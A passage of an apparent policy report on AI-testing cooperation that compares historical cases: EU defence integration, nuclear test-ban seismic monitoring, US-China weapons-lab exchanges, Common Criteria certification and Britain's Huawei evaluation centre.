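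The Commission began with its powers over the single market. Governments could exempt arms purchases from the market's rules on security grounds, and the Commission argued that they were abusing the exemption. It took several cases to the European Court of Justice and won. It then used the threat of more lawsuits to persuade governments to accept two directives in 2009, one on buying defence equipment and one on moving it between member states. This is fairly close to functional spillover, because the exemption left a gap in the single market.

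The next step had more to do with ambition. Michel Barnier, the commissioner for the internal market, set up a defence task force in 2011 and helped put defence research on the agenda. Jean-Claude Juncker, who became Commission president in 2014, wanted to show that the Commission could handle more than technical questions. He announced the European Defence Fund in September 2016. This surprised the task force, which had to fit the fund into its own plan at the last minute.

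The Fund pays for joint defence research and helps governments develop weapons together. Since the Commission had no powers over defence, its lawyers relied on treaty articles about industrial competitiveness and research. One official justified this to Haroche (2019) by saying that the "defence industry is like any other industry and produces jobs". Some members of the European Parliament objected that a programme meant to give Europe strategic autonomy was obviously about more than industry, but Parliament approved the Fund by 328 votes to 231 in April 2019 (Haroche, 2019, *EU defence policy is becoming increasingly supranational*). The Commission had asked for €13 billion over seven years and got about €8 billion.

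The choice of legal basis changed who made the decisions. Industrial policy goes through the Commission, the Parliament and majority votes among governments, whereas defence ministries were used to deciding unanimously and meeting by themselves. At the first meetings on the Fund's forerunner, some national representatives asked when the Commission's officials would leave the room.

Haroche developed this into an explicitly neofunctionalist account in 2020. It centres on cultivated spillover, in which the Commission used its existing powers to gain a role it lacked. Governments had their own reasons to go along. *Isomorphic Spillover and Its Limits* (Bora, 2026) cites Haroche's finding that smaller countries accepted a strong Commission because they feared that France, with its competitive arms industry, would otherwise dominate the spending.

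The Fund also led to a common policy toward outsiders, much as Schmitter's externalization hypothesis predicts. Once governments were pooling money for weapons, they had to decide which companies could receive it. The Commission wanted to exclude firms under foreign control, Sweden wanted looser rules because American and British companies owned part of its arms industry, and the US ambassador to NATO warned against protectionism. The governments agreed to admit foreign-controlled firms if the host country vouched for them. The outsiders who complained were allies, so a common policy toward outsiders need not distinguish allies from rivals.

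### Russia and the United States

The rival explanation is that Europe integrated its defence because the world became more dangerous. Haroche himself gives outside events a large role. Juncker took office during the 2014 Ukraine crisis, and Britain, which had opposed defence cooperation at the European level, voted to leave the EU in 2016. Some of his interviewees thought Donald Trump's effect on confidence in the United States was the most important trigger.

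Bora goes further and argues that outside pressure came earlier than the Commission's activism and mattered more. In his account, the EU expands its powers because it competes with states and comes to imitate them, a process he calls isomorphic spillover. But his evidence on timing is mixed. The Commission published papers on the arms industry in 1996 and 1997, comparing Europe's small firms with the much larger ones then forming in the United States, and in 2003 it gathered a group, mostly from industry, to advise it on security research. All this was long before Russia annexed Crimea, though it led to little spending.

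The sums increased mainly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The table draws on Bora's list of the main measures.

| Year | Measure | Money | Treaty powers behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Directives on arms purchases and transfers | None | Single market |
| 2021 | European Defence Fund | €8 billion over seven years | Industry and research |
| 2023 | Grants for buying arms jointly | €310 million | Industry |
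| 2023 | Grants for ammunition production | €500 million | Industry and single market |
| 2025 | Security Action for Europe (SAFE) | €150 billion in loans | Economic policy |
| 2025 | European Defence Industry Programme | €1.5 billion in grants | Mainly industry and single market |

SAFE, which governments agreed in May 2025, lets countries borrow for up to 45 years to buy weapons, on better terms than many could get alone. The Commission approved the first national spending plans in January 2026. EU leaders had also agreed in December 2025 to borrow €90 billion to support Ukraine over the following two years, and the Commission proposed using two-thirds of it for military aid.

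The single market seems very unlikely to have led to loans on this scale without a war. But the war does not explain why the money went through the Commission, when governments already had their own defence agency and most belonged to NATO. The most likely explanation is that outside threats created the demand for the loans, and sixty years of common institutions are why the Commission met it.

The Commission now funds defence but has little authority over it. National governments still decide what threatens them and which weapons they need. Bora contrasts the Fund with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose programme managers can back risky projects and cancel them almost at will. He cites a European Parliament estimate that only €40–90 million of the Fund goes to disruptive technologies. *Lessons from EU Space Programmes for Collective Defence* predicts that controlling the Fund will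 not give the Commission influence over the use of force.

### What the Network lacks

Technical cooperation in Europe spilled over into defence very slowly. The directives of 2009 came 58 years after the coal and steel treaty, and the Fund came twelve years after that. The Network has existed for two years, so the lack of a similar result so far is weak evidence that it won't produce one.

The institutions matter more, because without a court the Commission could not have threatened governments over their arms purchases, and without a budget it would have had nothing to offer defence ministries. The Network has no court or budget. It also has no treaty, so it has no executive whose staff could look for gaps in one.

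The Network most resembles the European case in that most of its members are allies. Five of the six coal and steel countries were already in NATO in 1951, and West Germany joined in 1955. One case is not enough to establish whether spillover requires an alliance. An alliance may also hinder spillover, because governments can take their security problems to the alliance instead.

A frightening AI incident could still lead quickly to a security agreement, as the outbreak of the Korean War led to a plan for a European army within four months. The agreement might borrow the testing institutes' methods, as the army's planners borrowed the High Authority's design. But national leaders would initiate it, and if the fear passed before parliaments voted, the agreement could fail as the Defence Community did.

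## When has technical work between rivals led to security agreements?

Most of the governments that built Europe's common institutions were already allies, so we can learn little from them about cooperation between enemies. Mitrany expected technical bodies to create ties between rivals. Nuclear scientists have tried this several times, but none of these efforts turned rivals into allies. American and Soviet seismologists worked out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests, and their work ended up in a treaty. American officials had to decide whether to help other nuclear powers prevent accidental or unauthorised explosions. American and Chinese weapons scientists visited one another's laboratories, but the visits ended in a spy scandal.

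### Earthquakes and explosions

Governments hesitate to sign a ban on nuclear tests if they cannot tell whether a rival is obeying it. Tests in the air are easy to notice because they scatter radioactive debris. But on 19 September 1957 the United States exploded a 1.7-kiloton device under Nevada, and its radioactive products stayed underground. Other countries could detect such a test only by its tremor, which is hard to distinguish from a small earthquake.

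The distance at which instruments could detect the tremor was disputed from the start. Rodolfo Console recounts in *The GSE Story* (2025) that the US Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for the American bombs, put the limit at 400 kilometres. Scientists protested, and the commission raised it to 3,700 kilometres because a station in Alaska had recorded the explosion. The Alaskan record was not very convincing either, since it contained many other signals of similar size from the same day.

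Washington and Moscow agreed to put the problem of detecting nuclear tests to a Conference of Experts, which opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958. The delegates generally agreed that instruments could detect tests in the atmosphere and the oceans. For underground tests, the British proposed 160 to 170 control posts around the world, each with about ten seismic sensors. The posts would identify 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, and inspectors would have to investigate the rest. The Soviet experts expected about 20 such cases a year, and the Americans expected about 100.

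More control posts would also have meant more foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union, so the disagreement was not only technical. None of the posts were ever built. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal. In effect, they limited the ban to tests that could be monitored without inspectors.

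### Three worldwide tests

Seismologists continued to meet in Geneva until 1973. Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, two researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete and that the experts needed a standing group with a mandate from governments. On 22 July 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference (now the Conference on Disarmament) created the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts. The group was to design a world network of seismic stations, the links to carry their data, and the centres to analyse it, while diplomats would decide whether nuclear testing should stop.

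Twenty-seven countries sent people to at least one of the first four sessions, including the United States, the Soviet Union, both German states, India and Pakistan. The Soviet Union missed the first session but had joined by August 1977. China stayed away longer, but a Chinese expert appears in the group's official photograph of July 1986, and by 1991 China was presenting its own research to the group.

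The group ran three worldwide exercises, called Group of Scientific Experts' Technical Tests (GSETTs). As in the AI institutes' joint tests, participants followed agreed instructions and compared results. They worked mostly on natural earthquakes, so no one had to share data about a bomb.

In GSETT-1, in 1984, stations reported a few measurements of each tremor, such as its arrival time and strength, over the World Meteorological Organization's network, which normally carries weather reports. The group running the test told the Conference on Disarmament that no earlier trial had regularly used that network. The basic exchange left out the full recordings, which take up far more space but help analysts work out how deep a tremor began. Depth helps them tell explosions from earthquakes, because most earthquakes begin deeper than anyone can bury a bomb. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed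 exchanging full recordings as well, and the group included them in its next test.

The group prepared GSETT-2 for four years. In late 1990, 24 countries took part in a week-long rehearsal, which the group reported to the Conference on Disarmament. The full test ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991, with 34 countries and 60 stations providing data for 42 days in a row. Centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington each analysed the data, and from 29 April a satellite link connected Moscow with Washington.

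The group reported many problems to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). About a fifth of the signals reached the centres after the deadline, and the centres also received more than 3,000 duplicate messages. Final bulletins were usually a day or two late, and a few were at least fifteen days late. Half the stations were in or around Europe, so the network picked up many European quarry blasts and had poor coverage of Africa and South America. More than half of the reported signals could not be matched to any event. The centres' results also differed, and only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins had been found by all four centres.

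GSETT-3 replaced the four centres with one, in Arlington, Virginia, which removed the need to reconcile four sets of results. It began full operation on 1 January 1995 (Ringdal, 1996) and ran until February 2000. More than 50 countries took part. The group had planned for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary seismic stations, and the centre eventually collected data from more than 200 sites, some of which monitored radioactive particles or sound waves in air or water. Its bulletins listed 99,212 events.

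By 1991, fifteen years after it began, the Group of Scientific Experts had still not studied how to tell an explosion from an earthquake, although it called the subject crucial. The omission may have helped the group survive the Cold War, because Soviet and American seismologists could argue about late messages and badly placed stations without accusing anyone of cheating.

### The test-ban treaty

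For most of its existence the group had a design but no treaty to use it in, until politics changed. The Soviet Union carried out its last test on 24 October 1990, the United States stopped testing in 1992, and the Clinton administration made a complete ban a main aim of its arms control policy. Governments negotiated the treaty in Geneva between 1994 and 1996. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of the Norwegian seismic institute by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, calls this "a window of political opportunity" and says the negotiators drew heavily on the group's results.

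All three authors worked at NORSAR, and Frode Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary throughout its twenty years, so they had reason to think well of it. But there is other evidence of the group's influence. The treaty organisation in Vienna took over the software written for the Arlington centre, and many of the group's members joined the organisation's staff or represented their countries on its technical committee. The treaty also kept the group's division of labour, so the Vienna organisation collects and distributes the data, and each government decides for itself whether a suspicious event was a bomb.

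The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. China signed it, but years of meetings with foreign seismologists do not seem to have affected the timing. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Siegfried Hecker (2026) recalls that Du Xiangwan, a senior Chinese weapons scientist, told him in 1994 that China would sign after a few more tests. Hecker was then director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. China carried out its last announced test on 29 July 1996, eight weeks before the treaty opened for signature.

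The treaty is still not in force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and better seismology would not necessarily have changed the result. Pierce Corden, an arms-control specialist, points out that the Senate also had to be confident that American weapons would remain reliable without tests.

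The monitoring network operates anyway. By late 2021 the Vienna organisation had certified 303 of its 337 planned facilities, and the network had detected all six North Korean nuclear tests.

### Locks for a rival's weapons

Governments sometimes want to help a rival because an accident in the rival's arsenal could start a war. A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone without the code from detonating a nuclear weapon. If a rival fits these locks, a rogue officer or a thief is less dangerous to everyone. But an engineer who explains the lock may also reveal something about the warhead.

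In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with some rivals but not others. The United States shared it with the Soviet Union in 1961–63 and Russia in 1994–2007, but withheld it from China in 1990–99 and Pakistan in 1998–2003.

Ding's explanation begins with how complex the technology is. A rival's engineers can often copy a simple device once they know the idea. In December 1962, for example, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the American locks in a public speech, so Soviet officials could learn about them without meeting any American engineers.

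More complex safety systems require tacit knowledge, which manuals can't fully convey and engineers learn by working with people who already have it. To share it, weapons designers from the two countries have to talk at length and trust one another enough to do so without giving away secrets or suspecting a trick. Ding therefore argues that earlier contact between the engineers makes sharing possible. American and Russian weapons scientists had been visiting one another's laboratories since 1992, but the Americans had no comparable contact with Pakistan.

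The risk of losing a military advantage explains the four decisions better than money does. Although the 1962 speech cost almost nothing, money does not explain the decisions, because the work in Russia cost far more than anything proposed for China and American taxpayers paid for much of it. China was also much further behind in nuclear testing. By the time testing stopped, the United States had carried out 1,054 tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China about 45. Hecker concedes that the Americans worked with the Russians as peers and that China would have had more to learn. A government worried about relative gains, as Grieco described, would share with Moscow and refuse Beijing and Islamabad even if all the engineers knew each other well. This explanation fits the four cases about as well as Ding's argument does.

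Political will is also hard to rule out as an explanation. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site in 1982 and returned with a Chinese request for help with coded locks. US Department of Energy officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. That objection was weaker for China, which the treaty recognises as a nuclear-weapon state, than for Pakistan. Hecker's Chinese hosts raised weapon safety again in 1994, and he recommended it as one of four subjects for joint work, but the State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear material.

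On both occasions, the engineers had made contact before officials stopped them. So contact was not enough, though it may have been necessary. Ding could reply that a few visits did not build the trust he has in mind, and that officials might have been less nervous if the scientists had known one another better. Four cases are too few to distinguish these explanations. Refusal may not have kept the technology from China, because Hecker and his colleagues suspected by 1994 that Russia had helped China with the locks.

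The Russian case looks most like technical work spilling over into a security agreement. In December 1994, two years after the first laboratory visits, the American and Russian governments signed an agreement on exchanging information about warhead safety. But the US Congress had already decided in 1991 to pay for securing Soviet weapons, because it feared that the collapsing country would lose control of them. The scientists put that policy into practice. Their cooperation did not outlast the political relationship, and Russia ended most of the joint security work in 2014, the year it seized Crimea.

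### American and Chinese weapons scientists

Hecker ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped create the exchanges with China, so his history of them is also a defence of his work. He describes it as one observer's perspective, and some of what he reports is useful to his critics.

The contacts began with ordinary physics. Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist from Shanghai, came to Los Alamos in July 1978 with a delegation interested in subjects such as fusion and lasers. Few people knew then that he also had close ties to China's weapons programme. He returned ten years later with five Chinese weapons scientists, including Yu Min, known as the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb.

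In June 1990, five Americans visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur. Only two were weapons scientists in the full sense. The other three had links to American intelligence analysis, and Hecker finds it extraordinary that the Chinese let them in. Each side was clearly using the visits to learn about the other.

In October 1994, Hecker led a group to China's main weapons laboratory, in Mianyang. His hosts spoke openly, even about the Tiananmen Square protests, and he came away with a list of possible joint projects, from laser fusion to environmental research. Hecker learned only later that China had carried out a nuclear test that week, which his hosts had not mentioned.

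The State Department had approved a formal programme that July. Officials from six American agencies supervised it, partly because they worried about espionage and about Chinese help for Pakistan's nuclear programme. Steering groups first met in 1995, workshops followed in 1996, and joint projects started in 1997. The two sides worked on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, verifying agreements, monitoring sites remotely and controlling exports. They did not share weapon designs.

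In June 1998 American and Chinese specialists spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for protecting nuclear material. A plant using such a system would regularly measure its plutonium and uranium and control who could get near them, so that a theft would be noticed quickly. The demonstration was the programme's most important event and took place at a civilian institute. Hecker complains that Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons designers as the official programme brought in more civilian laboratories. He had hoped to build trust on less sensitive subjects and then move on to weapon safety, which is roughly the progression neofunctionalists would expect, but the programme ended before he could try.

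### The Cox report

In 1998, a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox began investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October it extended the inquiry to the weapons laboratories. A Chinese informant had approached the CIA in Taiwan in 1995 with documents about American warheads, including the W-88, a modern submarine-launched weapon. In its classified report of January 1999, the committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American weapons.

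On 6 March 1999 the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors had Lee held in solitary confinement but never charged him with espionage. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised. Hecker still describes Lee's security violations as egregious.

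A separate government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah was more cautious in April 1999. It found that China had obtained classified information on American weapons through espionage, which had probably sped up its weapons programme. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also advised the government to assess the laboratory contacts separately, since they could improve safety and help prevent proliferation.

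Nobody took that advice. American agencies and members of Congress discouraged further contact, and China broke off relations with the Energy Department's laboratories. Hecker writes that investigators have never proved the allegations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos itself, though the Jeremiah panel had no doubt that China had obtained secrets from somewhere.

When relations improved a few years later, the two sides could not agree on how to describe their earlier work. Hu Side, who had led the Chinese weapons laboratory, wanted to resume cooperation, but General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw nuclear weapons research, insisted on a letter stating that the work had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the American official in charge of the laboratories, tried several times in 2005 and 2006 to get the Bush administration to agree, but it would accept only "legal", not "beneficial".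 Qian had personal reasons to insist on both. The Cox report had persuaded many Chinese people that their celebrated weapons scientists had relied on stolen designs, and some of the scientists' relatives seemed to believe it.

### What critics of the exchanges argue

Critics think the United States gave away too much. *Containment Breach*, a recent congressional report, argues that the Energy Department failed to protect its research and let China use it for military purposes. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* attributes much of China's success in civilian nuclear power to the systematic acquisition of foreign technology. Yanliang Pan's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy* argues instead that steady engagement benefited both countries. Pan and Hecker are writing a history of civilian nuclear cooperation together, so their accounts are not independent.

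Hecker believes that the Chinese mainly wanted to learn how American laboratories train people, test computer models against experiments and attract good scientists. China then rebuilt its weapons laboratory along similar lines, and he now judges it competitive with the American ones in most of the methods for maintaining weapons without testing them. If he is right, legal visits strengthened a rival, which gives the critics a better argument than stolen blueprints would.

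He replies that China would have advanced anyway and that the United States lost one of its few ways to observe the Chinese programme. The first claim is plausible, because China had built a hydrogen bomb by 1967 without American help and kept improving its laboratories after the exchanges ended. But nobody can say how much longer China's advances would have taken if its scientists had never seen Los Alamos.

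### What survived

Civilian cooperation on nuclear security continued. Before the 2008 Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved protection at 11 facilities near the venues and removed radioactive sources from 13 sites. In 2011 the two governments agreed to set up a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing, and it opened in March 2016. Hecker believes that China's weapons sites also benefited through their contacts with the civilian institutes, though he admits that the Americans could not check this.

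Some weapons specialists stayed in touch through universities. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, describe a programme that Stanford University ran with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, on subjects such as terrorism with radioactive material. Hecker's Chinese colleagues had at first told him that such terrorism was mainly a foreign problem, but several visits and the approaching Olympics persuaded them otherwise.

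By 2026 little official contact remained. According to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, strategic competition has derailed the two governments' engagement on nuclear security. NTI and two Chinese organisations still brought experts together at the training centre on 28 and 29 July 2026. In a 2020 review cited by Hecker, Brad Roberts found that similar dialogues had helped each side understand the other's thinking but had not changed policy for long or done much to reduce mistrust.

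### What the leaders wanted

| | Seismic monitoring | Nuclear weapon safety | American and Chinese laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main period | 1958–96 | 1961–2007 | 1978–99 |
| What the experts exchanged | Earthquake data and methods of analysis | The idea of coded locks, then more complex safety and security methods | Visits, basic science, and methods for guarding nuclear material |
| What leaders wanted | A partial ban by 1963 and a complete one in the 1990s | Fewer accidents and thefts, without giving away secrets | Scientific progress in Beijing; safer material in Washington, with growing fear of spies |
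| Security agreement | Treaties of 1963 and 1996 | US–Russian agreement of 1994; nothing similar with China or Pakistan | None between the weapons laboratories |
| What happened later | The network operates, but the 1996 treaty is not in force | Russia ended most joint work in 2014 | Some civilian work and expert meetings survived |

The seismic case comes closest to technical work producing an agreement, since two of the joint tests took place before the treaty negotiations began. But American and Soviet leaders had been discussing a test ban since 1958, long before the group existed, so its members did not create the demand for a treaty. Their work sped up the negotiations once governments wanted a treaty, because the negotiators did not have to design a monitoring system from scratch or argue about whether one could work.

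This valuable contribution depended on who took part. Soviet seismologists had worked on the design of the verification system for almost two decades, so Moscow did not have to trust an American invention. If the Network developed a way to verify an AI agreement without China, Beijing would be seeing a rival's design for the first time.

The laboratory exchanges included both rivals, but they still failed when the politics turned against them. Russian and Chinese weapons institutes also began working together in the early 1990s, on topics closer to weapon design than anything the Americans would discuss, and a Chinese letter of 2020 described the cooperation as continuing. Russia and China were growing closer politically during those years, while the United States and China were moving apart. Based on subject matter alone, we would have expected the American exchanges to be the ones that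 lasted, because they dealt with guarding plutonium, which is much less sensitive than designing weapons.

Scientific exchanges between the United States and China in the 1970s fit this account less well. The historian Pete Millwood, whom Hecker cites, argues that they helped the two countries establish formal relations in 1979. The two governments had been bitter enemies, and they then worked together against the Soviet Union, which is close to security alignment. But American scientists had been trying to restart the exchanges since 1966 and made almost no progress until President Nixon went to Beijing in 1972, by which time both governments already feared the Soviet Union. The scientists probably helped to maintain the relationship between Nixon's visit and the 1979 agreement, and that may be as much as officials in today's US–China talks on AI can expect from their own scientists.

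## What happened to earlier international schemes for testing computer security?

Governments have tested commercial products for computer security since the 1980s. Two of their arrangements resemble AI testing more closely than anything in nuclear history does, because AI testing institutes also mostly examine commercial products, while the nuclear exchanges dealt with government-owned weapons. One is the Common Criteria, a standard that lets a company test a product in one country and use the result in dozens of others. The other is a laboratory in Banbury, England, where staff with British security clearance examined equipment made by the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei.

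### From the Orange Book to a shared standard

In 1983 the National Computer Security Center, part of the US National Security Agency (NSA), published criteria for deciding how far to trust a computer with classified information. Engineers called them the Orange Book because of the cover. The criteria defined seven classes, from D for systems that met no higher standard to A1 for systems whose makers had formally verified the design. Each class required both a set of security features and a degree of scrutiny, so a product with few features could not get a high grade however carefully its makers had built it.

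France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain published a joint alternative in 1991, the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), which treated a product's security features separately from how closely they were scrutinized. Canada had its own criteria. A company that wanted to sell the same firewall to the American, Canadian and German governments might have to pay for three evaluations. The six countries therefore merged their criteria into the Common Criteria, first published in 1996.

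In October 1998, Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States agreed to accept one another's security certificates. A larger arrangement followed in May 2000, and the current one replaced it in 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI.

The history up to this point fits the functionalist account. Separate national tests were wasteful, specialists found a common method, and governments adopted it. But many of the specialists worked for intelligence agencies. The NSA represented the United States alongside NIST, and the British and Canadian representatives came from their countries' agencies for intercepting foreign communications. Some of these ties remain. *Members of the CCRA*, Common Criteria's list of national schemes, places Canada's scheme inside the Communications Security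 Establishment, the country's signals-intelligence agency. Several of the founding states had shared secrets since the Second World War, so their cooperation on certificates cannot have caused their security alignment.

### How one country's test counts in another

Suppose a South Korean company wants to sell a firewall to the Canadian government. It first writes a security target, a document that states what the firewall should protect against and how. It then pays a licensed laboratory in South Korea to check the design, test the features and try to break in. The South Korean certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which Canada accepts without repeating the test. Before a country may issue certificates that others recognise, experts from existing members watch its evaluators at work.

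The certificate gives an assurance level from 1 to 7, which describes how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product. At level 1 they mainly check that the product works as documented. At level 4 they also examine source code, and at level 7 the developer must supply a formal mathematical treatment of the design. The company chooses what the security target covers, so a higher level doesn't necessarily mean a safer product. Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002, and Microsoft kept issuing security patches for it for years.

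Under the 2000 arrangement, members recognised certificates up to level 4. Under the 2014 version, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, they recognise levels above 2 only if the product meets a collaborative protection profile. Companies, laboratories and governments write these profiles together, and each profile sets detailed requirements and tests for one type of product, such as disk encryption. Without such a profile, a firewall certified at level 4 in Germany counts as level 2 in Japan.

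American officials had pushed for the change. They argued that evaluations at the higher levels took too long and relied too much on each laboratory's judgement, so two certificates at the same level might not mean the same thing. A profile specifies which tests every laboratory should run. Several European countries, some with large smart-card industries, wanted to keep the deeper evaluations. They continued to recognise these among themselves under a separate agreement, SOG-IS (1999), and so accepted more of one another's judgement than the wider group did.

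AI testers are likely to face the same difficulty. An institute can accept a partner's score on a fixed set of questions fairly easily because it can rerun the test. It has to rely much more on trust when a partner's red team reports that it attacked a model for three weeks and found nothing.

Both the European agreement and the earlier Common Criteria arrangement let a government refuse another member's certificate when it wants a product to protect classified information. Hoffmann would have expected this exception. The agencies that designed the scheme were willing to rely on one another's tests for ordinary government purchases, but they kept the right to decide for themselves which products would protect their secrets.

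### Who belongs

The arrangement had 36 members in August 2026, according to the Common Criteria website. Half issue certificates, and the other half only accept them.

| Region | Issue and accept certificates | Only accept certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and Turkey | France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Spain, Sweden, Turkey | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Slovakia, Ukraine, the United Kingdom |
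| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, India, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea | Bangladesh, Indonesia, New Zealand, Pakistan |
| Middle East and Africa | Qatar | Ethiopia, Israel, Jordan |
| North America | Canada, the United States | None |

Neither China nor Russia belongs. Eight of the nine countries in the AI testing Network do, and Kenya is the exception.

The scheme has spread well beyond the group that started it. All five founders were in NATO, but only 19 of today's 36 members are. Some of the newer members are not allies of one another. India and Pakistan both belonged when they fought each other in May 2025, and Turkey does not recognise the government of Cyprus. Membership is less demanding for these rivals than it may seem, because Pakistan and Cyprus issue no certificates and nobody has to rely on their laboratories.

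The arrangement is a case of what Schmitter calls encapsulation, because its members work together on certificates but have not become an alliance. Finland and Sweden joined NATO in 2023 and 2024, after more than twenty years in the arrangement, but they did so because Russia had invaded Ukraine. The members have not added intelligence sharing or export controls to their work on certificates. They have also not agreed to shut out companies from non-member countries, and European schemes have certified Huawei's routers.

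A scheme can also last while some of its founders lose interest. Britain stopped issuing certificates in October 2019. In a statement in Common Criteria's *News and Events*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained that few companies wanted British certificates and that testing individual products was becoming less relevant to security as a whole. Since June 2019, Common Criteria certificates have moved to an archive after five years. AI developers replace their models much more often than that, so an AI certificate could be out of date within months.

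### China's compulsory certificates

China adopted the text of the Common Criteria as a national standard in 2001, and Russia later did much the same. This let both countries use the method without joining the arrangement or having to accept foreign certificates, but their own certificates were not recognized abroad.

In January 2008 Chinese regulators announced that 13 types of security product, including firewalls, secure routers and anti-spam software, would need a Chinese certificate to be sold in China. The rule was to start in May 2009, and only laboratories chosen by the Chinese authorities could do the testing. Foreign companies feared that they would have to hand over source code and details of their encryption, which might then reach Chinese competitors or intelligence agencies. The United States, the European Union and Japan objected, partly through the World Trade Organization.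 In April 2009 China postponed the rule to May 2010 and limited it to products bought by the government. The dispute never became a formal WTO case.

The complaint about source code was a little one-sided, because evaluators under the Common Criteria also read source code at level 4. But a company using the Common Criteria can choose a laboratory in any of 18 countries, and most private customers do not ask for a certificate. The Chinese plan would have required companies to use one government's laboratories to sell in a large market. Sharing source code also creates a strong security externality, since the code that helps an evaluator find a flaw can help an attacker exploit it.

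Chinese officials were also reasonably concerned that accepting foreign certificates would mean relying on schemes run partly by the NSA and its partners, which also worked to break into Chinese systems. China and the arrangement's members agreed on how to test a firewall, but that did not settle whose results to trust. Even if Beijing adopted the Network's testing methods, that disagreement could remain.

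### Britain's Huawei laboratory

Britain tried to test equipment from China, a rival, without joining any scheme with the Chinese government. Huawei had supplied British telephone networks since the mid-2000s, and officials worried that China might use the equipment to spy on Britain or shut down its networks. In November 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury under an agreement between Huawei and the British government.

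Huawei owned the centre and paid for it. GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, took the lead in choosing senior managers, and staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. An oversight board, set up in 2014, reported to the government every year. The head of the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, chaired the board, with a senior Huawei executive as his deputy. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering with the centre.

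The staff read Huawei's source code, looked for weaknesses and rebuilt parts of British phone companies' networks to test the equipment in realistic conditions. They also had to show that the source code they had read was the code running in Britain. To do this, they would turn the source code into a working program themselves and compare it with the version that Huawei had shipped. If the two did not match, a clean result might describe software that nobody was using. (AI testers have a similar problem when a developer changes a model between the test and the release.)

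Testers could rarely confirm that the source code they inspected matched the software in use. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* records that Huawei and the evaluation centre achieved a repeatable build for only one product, after a great deal of effort. The board also found that normal support for some important third-party software would end in 2020, although Huawei planned to support the products that used it for longer. The board could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks.

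The next report, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, was harsher. In it, the NCSC described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering, and the board found no material progress on the problems it had raised a year earlier. The centre had completed 39 product evaluations in 2018, up from 27 the year before, and had told phone companies about several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems, some of which had survived from earlier versions of the products. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but had not yet given the board a detailed plan.

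The NCSC did not think that the Chinese state had caused the defects. Guo Ping, then Huawei's rotating chairman, went further and presented the report as confirmation that Huawei's equipment had no backdoors (Huawei, 2019). The evidence did not support his claim, because the evaluators had found careless work that any skilled attacker could exploit, and they still could not confirm that the code they had read was the code in use.

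The board's members, including those from Huawei, approved both reports unanimously. The centre did well at testing, finding and publishing serious faults in a product whose maker was paying for the tests. The British government still had to decide what to do with the results.

### From limited access to a ban

On 28 January 2020 the government decided to allow Huawei a limited role in Britain's 5G networks. In *Foreign Secretary's statement on Huawei*, Dominic Raab told Parliament that phone companies should keep "high risk vendors" out of the most sensitive parts of their networks and limit them to 35 per cent of the rest. He credited the centre's oversight board with giving Britain more knowledge of Huawei than any other country had.

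On 15 May the United States tightened its sanctions. Huawei had been on an American trade blacklist for a year, but it had stockpiled parts and designed replacements. The new rule stopped companies, including those outside the United States, from making Huawei's chips with American tools unless they had a licence. An NCSC analysis concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' chips or develop its own tools, which would normally take decades. British evaluators would then have to examine unfamiliar equipment that Huawei had built in a hurry.

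The American rule, which was aimed at Huawei's chips, also made it impossible for Britain to test them. The testing centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the blacklist, so the NCSC believed that Huawei could no longer legally send the centre the affected equipment or designs.

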